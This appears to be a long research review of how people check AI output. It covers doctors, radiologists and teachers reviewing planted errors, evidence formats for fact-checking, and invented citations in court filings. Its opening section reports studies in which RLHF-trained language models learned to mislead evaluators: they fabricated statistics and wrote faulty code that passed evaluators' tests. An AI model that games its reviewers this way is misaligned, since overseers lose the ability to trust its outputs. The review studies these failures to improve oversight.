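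Training increased the share of outputs that people approved, but hardly increased the share that were correct. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as before, so they had not become lazier.

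The models fabricated evidence both before and after training, but before training it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, one model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The models also stopped switching sides halfway through their arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training had typically failed the first.

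A later re-examination casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code for the reading task cut each story to a few hundred words. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The language model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so the language model could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing.

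Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both programs the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not have people judge the new outputs. When they used the newer model with the original shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

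Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that human supervisors with little time can't check a long article either. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of poorly informed supervision, but the original paper presented it as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. The evaluators' judgements still show that a model can learn to fool people when whoever rewards it can't check the facts. They don't show how often this happens when a developer trains a model with full information, and the size of the effect is probably inflated.

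*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction. The same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements on a test set about a marketplace. The results do not show whether readers became worse at noticing these problems.

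### Evidence without a verdict

A model can argue for almost any answer, but it can't change what a source says. Two experiments tested whether showing people the source text works better than showing them the model's opinion of it.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where this checker was least sure and its verdict was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it.

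Without help, people were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Showing them the search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3 per cent, and no other kind of help produced a significant improvement. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, people given this evidence scored 79.3 per cent, against 71.3 per cent for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent, against 61.5. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 85 per cent when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

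One group read two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the arguments. This weakens the case for showing people both sides, which had looked promising in the exam experiment and the first Modulo study. Arguing both sides seems to keep people from relying too much on the model, but it doesn't reliably help them find the right answer.

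Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a larger difference. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had planted. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and the third had an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the detail. Participants believed the explanation came from a different AI that was checking whether the detail was correct.

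| Material | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers each group judged were wrong. People with the AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers but hardly ever rejected a correct one, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. They felt as sure of their judgements as everyone else.

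The paragraphs were quicker to use than the full article and worked about as well overall, but a short extract can omit the sentence needed to check an answer. For answers that summarised or combined several parts of the article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over people with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

Source text helps only people who read it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that people used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, although they went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

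Source text that the model did not write, shown without a verdict, is therefore most likely to inform a reviewer. An argument against the answer can also make people less likely to accept a wrong one, but the evidence for this is weaker. A fluent argument for the answer mostly persuades reviewers rather than informs them, especially when it comes with a verdict. Web search falls in between, because its value depends on whether reviewers look for evidence that the answer is wrong and would recognise it.

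Even good evidence may not help everyone. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with people who had become more practised at checking facts, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, reduced it.

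## Doctors and teachers reviewing planted errors

In the experiments on reasoning and search, most of the people who judged exam answers, legal questions and web claims were lay people. Doctors who check diagnoses and teachers who check grades have years of practice at those tasks, so they might be expected to notice more errors.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions. They could use their usual reference sources and read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o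 on each case.

Half the doctors saw the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the work. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The largest single item was the doctor's top diagnosis, worth 18 points if it was the best one and 9 if it was a reasonable alternative.

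Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six vignettes, although only three contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound vignettes, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. If every doctor also finished all six cases, each group made 132 diagnoses, of which roughly 31 were wrong with planted errors and 12 without. The 19 extra mistakes would all have come from the 66 flawed cases, so the planted errors would have changed the outcome in a little under a third of them.

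The two groups may have performed differently on the sound vignettes. A doctor who caught one planted error might have distrusted the next recommendation even though it was sound, so some of the loss could have come from the sound vignettes. Catching an error might instead have made the doctor more careful with every case, and then the loss on the flawed vignettes would have been larger than 28 points.

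About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Those who never opened a recommendation could neither follow nor detect the error. If the errors affected only those who opened the recommendations, their loss on the flawed vignettes would be closer to 40 points than 28.

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost more. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes this limitation and treats the result only as a sign that training did not prevent the problem in this group.

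### What experience adds

Dratsch and colleagues ran an older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, to test whether years of practice protect a reviewer. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

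| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as the novices did, though still fewer than half. A hospital that assessed its staff only when the software was working well would not learn which of them could catch a mistake.

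The drop could be larger or smaller in a clinic. Suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the test images, far more often than with systems in clinical use, which may have made participants more suspicious. But no patient depended on the answer, so they may also have looked less carefully.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong advice from a human colleague also misleads doctors. If so, the trial may have measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general. Neither the trial nor the mammogram experiment can settle this, because all the advice in them was labeled as coming from an AI. Testing the objection would require giving doctors identical advice, labeled as an AI's in some cases and a human colleague's in others.

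Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run such a test in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 265 doctors in the United States and Canada. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-ray cases with advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

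Wrong advice made both kinds of doctor much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but they were no better at resisting it. Their expertise did help, as about 28 per cent of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 17 per cent of the other doctors. But another 28 per cent of radiologists got both of those cases wrong, as did 42 per cent of the others.

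*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, June 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a checklist that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the work deserved a 2. The proposed grade was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

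The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each was from the deserved grade. A teacher who kept the 5 was off by three points.

With the harsh grade, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.39 points when they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 points when they thought an AI system had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background raises it to 0.30 points, the 22 per cent that Goulas and colleagues report. With the lenient grade, the averages were 1.94 points for a colleague and 1.82 for an AI system, a difference that was not statistically significant.

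Teachers corrected overly lenient grades about as well when the grades were labelled as an AI system's as when they were labelled as a colleague's, but they did not correct them very well. Under either label, they ended up further from the right grade in the lenient version than in the harsh one. The confidence interval for the effect of the AI label on lenient grades runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades remains possible, although a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

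The checklist was on the screen, so a teacher could find the right grade by counting. The experiment therefore measures how willing teachers are to overrule a wrong grade more than how good they are at detecting one. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that real grading is more ambiguous. Ambiguity could lead teachers to rely on the software more or to judge more independently.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI grader because they took strictness as a sign of competence. They asked the teachers to rate the grader, and in the harsh version its perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73 per cent of the label's effect. This is weak evidence. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The ratings also fit the explanation poorly, because teachers rated the AI system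 as less able than a colleague even in the harsh version, though by a smaller margin than in the lenient one.

The teachers said they distrusted AI, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Similarly, the radiologists who rated the supposed AI advice lower did not act on that opinion.

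Familiarity with technology did not help either. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and the less confident. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the comparisons are tentative. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that training has to show people when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong.

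Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore largely right. The AI label had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy. Teachers made their error even when the grade came from a colleague, and the AI label made it larger by a fraction of a point. The label can even help when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI system.

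The objection explains the harm but does not reduce it. Gaube and colleagues observe that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software can attach a recommendation to every case before anyone has looked at it.

### Missing an error and being led to one

A doctor can give a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice for two reasons. Some doctors would have missed the right diagnosis anyway and don't notice that the advice is wrong. Others would have found the right diagnosis on their own, but the advice misleads them.

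Separating the harm done by wrong advice from the lack of good advice requires a group that works without advice. If 70 out of 100 doctors would diagnose a case correctly on their own, 90 with right advice and 60 with wrong advice, the gap between right and wrong advice is 30 doctors. But the wrong advice would have misled only ten of them, because the other 20 would also have missed the diagnosis without any advice.

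Qazi's trial, the mammogram experiment and the X-ray experiment all compared wrong advice with right advice. The gaps they found therefore include the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, and probably overstate how many doctors the errors misled. A 28-point loss on the flawed vignettes does not mean that the doctors would have done 28 points better without ChatGPT.

Other experiments did include people working without AI, and they show that incorrect AI advice leads people into error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI recommendations helped them greatly, but incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

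An AI system can also cause a doctor to miss a cancer by failing to flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with AI prompts. The study was small, and its cases were chosen to include an unusually high share of AI errors. But the readers had found many of these cancers without help, so a lack of ability can't explain the drop. Someone reading an agent's report faces a similar risk when the agent leaves out a problem that they would have looked for.

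Experts also turn down good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, covered in the same review, 50 doctors worked through difficult vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why the doctors benefited so little from the model, but one suggestion is that they dismissed correct ideas that contradicted their first impression. A doctor who habitually dismissed suggestions would also reject planted errors, even without being able to tell good advice from bad.

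Gaube and colleagues suggest that giving AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a view and made little difference afterwards. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first may therefore protect them from bad advice but also reduce the benefit of good advice.

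### Explanations for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues also tested whether the format of an AI's explanation affects which errors experts catch. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each was given scans and a short description for 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

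The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the model support a narrower conclusion.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
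|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, the table counts only the diagnosis ranked first. The ranges come from separate figures for cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and where it was not.

Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better mainly because they followed correct diagnoses more often, though GPT-4 was also correct slightly more often when it gave its reasoning. Reasoning traces had much the same effect on the high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

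The ranked list did worst. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in most cases, and overall they were not significantly more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. Radiologists may also have followed the first choice because the list, unlike the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, gave no argument against it.

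These comparisons rest on few mistakes by GPT-4, which got four cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning, five with the bare diagnosis and seven with the list. The wrong cases were not always the same, so mistakes may have been easier to see in some formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They note that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

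Earlier research was also mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Jabbour and co-authors showed nine hospital cases to 572 clinicians in 13 US states. Explanations of how the AI system had read the image did not significantly protect the clinicians from a systematically biased system. But in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, wrong AI results swayed radiologists less when a box outlined the suspicious region. A box shows radiologists where to check the image, much as a quotation from a source lets readers check a claim.

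The same pilot study found that wrong AI results influenced radiologists less when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's finding than when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. Radiologists may feel that disagreeing with the AI is riskier when its finding is on record, even if they are right to disagree.

### Accuracy ratings from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a follow-up trial of nudges meant to direct doctors' attention to the errors. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and every doctor's recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and, for each case,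 a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured light.

Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be very small. If the information made no difference on the sound vignettes, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. That gain isn't directly comparable to the 28-point loss in the first trial, which used an earlier model and compared different groups.

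The rating was the average of three language models' stated confidence in the recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences listed the models in the trial's registered plan as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. If the benchmark figure were 85 per cent, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 40 would average 75 and turn the light red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 70 would average 90 and turn it orange, so a much lower rating from one model would produce only a mild warning.

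Doctors could use the coloured light to decide which of the six cases to doubt, but not the benchmark figure, which, like a general warning, applied equally to all of them. The doctors received both together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed, but the light is the more likely reason for any improvement in telling sound recommendations from flawed ones.

Other models may have done much of the detecting. Both groups of doctors had the same AI training and the same vignettes, but those who relied on their own reading scored lower. The result doesn't show that doctors became better at finding errors by themselves. They may have read the flagged cases more closely, or they may have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the three models rating it. Either change would help patients, but only closer reading would still help when the rating is wrong.

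The doctors' expertise could still have mattered after a red light showed them where to look, because the light did not give them the right diagnosis. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can go back to the symptoms and test results and work out a different diagnosis. The lay people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had no better answers to replace the ones they doubted. The doctors' trial had no lay group, so this comparison is only suggestive.

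The planted errors may also have made the raters' task easier than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was rating ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that the researchers had altered, and it might well flag an alteration it would not have written. It is more likely to miss a mistake of its own. Claude and Gemini could catch that mistake, unless they would make the same one. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three doctors who examined the patient separately.

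If all three models gave the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the doctor would see a green light. The registered design kept a standard safety warning on the screen even then. But the breast-screening readers missed far more cancers when the AI system flagged nothing, and a doctor who has learned to focus on the red cases has less reason to check the green ones closely.

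## Invented sources in court filings and published reports

People should be more likely to catch invented sources in court than anywhere else, because lawyers, unlike the doctors and teachers in these experiments, have opponents looking for their mistakes. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions by volume and page number, so anyone with access to a law library can look them up. Opposing lawyers have the training to do this, a client who pays them to find weaknesses, and a chance to tell the judge before the ruling.

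### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, and the firm acknowledged that some of these were AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge on 18 April to apologise.

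Sullivan & Cromwell had a training requirement, a verification rule and a separate citation review that should have prevented these mistakes. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has done so. In the modules, the firm warns lawyers about invented cases and inaccurate quotations and tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". If the firm enforced the requirement, whoever used the tool had already been explicitly warned. As with the doctors in Qazi's trial, training did not prevent the mistakes.

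The firm's office manual requires lawyers to check all AI output independently before sending anything to a court or client, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). Dietderich wrote that lawyers had not followed the firm's protocols in this case. The rule failed because they skipped the check, so the case doesn't show how well they would have done it. A colleague reading the finished motion would have had trouble noticing the omission, because a verified citation looks the same on the page as an unverified one.

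The firm's citation review, which applies to its legal work in general whether or not a lawyer used AI, is more informative about detection. In passages of the letter quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), Dietderich said that this review had missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed at least partly manual. The quoted passages don't show whether the reviewers looked up the cases and overlooked the discrepancies or hardly looked.

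The firm listed roughly 40 corrections to the motion and the documents filed with it. The errors included wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Some of the corrections fixed the formatting of references to human rights reports, not fabrications. Above the Law attributes these formatting mistakes to ordinary human error.

Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm representing Prince Global Holdings and other companies that objected to the proceedings, alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to the problem. Dietderich learned of it on 16 April, a week after the filing. Looking up the citations would have been enough to find the errors, without any special skill in recognising AI prose. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed all its filings in the case again and reported no other errors that it believed came from AI.

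Boies Schiller had made a similar apology earlier that year, in a proposed class action against Amazon. An attorney at its smaller co-counsel, Just Food Law, used generative AI for a filing, and Law360 reports that the Boies Schiller lawyers failed to catch the hallucinated content. Yet the firm later caught fabrications in an opponent's filing. Motive is a plausible explanation, because lawyers hope to file a co-counsel's draft but look for errors in an opponent's brief. Different lawyers may have handled the two cases, though, and the errors may not have been equally obvious.

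Adding more reviewers on the same side may help little if each relies on the others. In a patent dispute between Lexos and Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of Lexos's lawyers had violated the federal rule on signing court papers. They had signed filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authorities nobody had checked.

### When the opponent misses it too

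Opposing lawyers don't always point out invented cases. *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota court order, describes how the judge found several nonexistent cases while reviewing the briefs on a motion to send a dispute to arbitration. The judge had already denied the motion on other grounds, so the invented cases did not affect the result. The opposing lawyer had not mentioned them, and the judge asked for an explanation of that as well. In a passage that the ABA Journal quotes, the court objected that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

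The ABA Journal also describes an earlier opinion in which a court declined to impose a sanction because the opponents had not reported the fabricated citations. The opponents appeared to have learned of the fabrications from the court's own order. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises lawyers to stop assuming that the authorities in an opponent's brief exist or support the point they are cited for.

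These cases came to light because a judge, or someone in the judge's office, looked up the citations. If the judge had accepted them too, nobody would have known. Opposing lawyers with a strong case on other grounds may have little reason to spend a client's money checking every citation.

### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, was the first of these cases to become widely known. It was decided in New York in June 2023. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription and used ChatGPT instead. According to the summary of the ruling in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines.

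When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them. They submitted apparent copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more false citations. Someone who asks a model for the source of its claim may receive a longer fabrication. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

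Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025 because there was little data on them. His collection had 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that his page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 12 October. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

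Many of these cases don't involve a lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People representing themselves have no firm to review their filings and often no subscription to a legal database.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's figures and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin is less worried and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." New cases have since fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

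The fall may be real, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the November total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, although Charlotin had listed only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures are by decision date, Charlotin added more than 200 older cases late, and may do the same with many from autumn 2026. Subtler errors that fewer people notice could also be replacing invented cases, which would lower the count without making filings more reliable.

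### Why the list gives no detection rate

Charlotin's list includes a false citation only after somebody notices it, the matter reaches a judge, and the judge writes about it. Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations, and notes that the list does not cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. The list therefore omits false citations that both sides and the judge accepted, and those that a lawyer corrected before any judge commented.

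The list therefore gives only some of the errors that people caught, and a detection rate also requires the number they missed. The list is compatible with very different rates. If 2,334 were 90 per cent of all filings with invented material, readers would have missed about 260, but if it were 1 per cent, they would have missed about 231,000. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the list also can't show that lawyers use AI badly more often than other people do.

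An audit that checks every item can find fabrications that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. It also found that preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would have to include the many briefs that no judge criticised.

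### A false citation without proof of AI

Readers who find a nonexistent case usually suspect AI, but they can't tell from the citation how it got there. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and had not been checked well enough, but could not explain where they came from and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief.

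The court did not determine where the two false citations came from. It removed them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the company Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident in its public tracker of AI failures, although the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish the source of a false citation. The entry recorded the lawyer's denial accurately, but it cited a real judgment for a conclusion that the judgment does not support.

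The lawyer's denial doesn't rule out AI. The lawyer had a reason to deny using it, and might have copied the citations from a document someone else had written with AI. People also get citations wrong without AI, as some of Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections show. In *Prososki v. Regan*, an earlier divorce appeal, the opponent alleged that AI had produced numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court struck the whole brief and dismissed the appeal.

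It is often unclear which tool was used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 321 recorded AI use only as "Implied" and another 145 gave the tool as "Unidentified". This weakens comparisons of AI products based on the list, though a client who loses an argument because of an invented case is harmed whether an AI or a person invented it.

### Checking that a case exists and that it supports the claim

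A lawyer can check whether a case exists by typing its citation into a legal database and seeing whether a case with that name appears. This takes a minute at most, and software can do it for a whole brief. Charlotin sells an automated reference checker, and other companies offer similar products. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read and understand the decision.

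Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes completely invented cases as the easiest hallucinations to catch. A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because a search for its citation will find it. A quick skim may also miss the error, since the case often concerns a related area of law.

The court's order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) gives an example of a brief that cited a real appeals court decision for the rule that judges reviewing a government agency's action may consider only the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had when it made its decision. The appeals court did write that review is "typically limited to the administrative record". But its sentence begins with "While", and it then explained that environmental cases are different and that courts have generally been willing to look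 at other evidence. A hurried reader who searched the decision for the key phrase would find it and could easily conclude that the brief was right.

An invented quotation from a real case is easier to expose. In a shipping dispute covered by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, a firm asked the court not to impose sanctions, arguing in part that its cases were real and only two quotations were invented. Checking that the cases existed would not have exposed the invented quotations, but searching the decisions for the quoted words would have, and that requires no knowledge of maritime law.

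AI products for lawyers retrieve real decisions before answering, to try to prevent these errors. Retrieval should reduce the number of invented cases, but the model can still misread what it retrieves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such systems at 17 to 33 per cent. Newer versions may do better. Any remaining errors that are misreadings of real cases take the longest to check.

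Specialised tools also give lawyers a reason to skip the check. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed motions containing false citations in a lawsuit over rebuilding a house in Carson, California, after a fire. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the homeowner's lawyers found nonexistent cases, quotations and holdings (what a court decided). The AI Incident Database identifies the tool as Irys, a legal AI product, and dates the incident to 31 March 2026. *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reported the law firm's admission on 13 August.

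State Farm's lawyers believed that the tool checked its own citations. This is a different mistake from trusting a chatbot that carries a warning about errors. If a product does compare each citation with a database, a lawyer can reasonably rely on it to confirm that a case exists. But without the tool's log, the lawyer can't tell whether it made the comparison, or whether it checked the quotation and the holding as well as the case name.

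### Filings that stayed wrong after a warning

Some lawyers failed to correct specific errors even after an opponent had pointed them out. In a Nevada case, lawyers from the anti-pornography group National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) and a local lawyer represented a woman suing several brothels. The local lawyer used AI to write a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One of the defendants, Bistro, replied that the motion cited sources that did not exist, contained false quotations, and cited real cases that did not support its claims.

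Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, quotes the judge's account of what followed. The woman's lawyers left the motion in place and filed a reply that contained new misquotations and dismissed Bistro's objections as quibbling. Bistro then filed a notice about the new misquotations. About a month later, the lawyers filed an amended motion, which still cited a nonexistent case, Cross, and a real case, Marcum, that did not address the point at issue.

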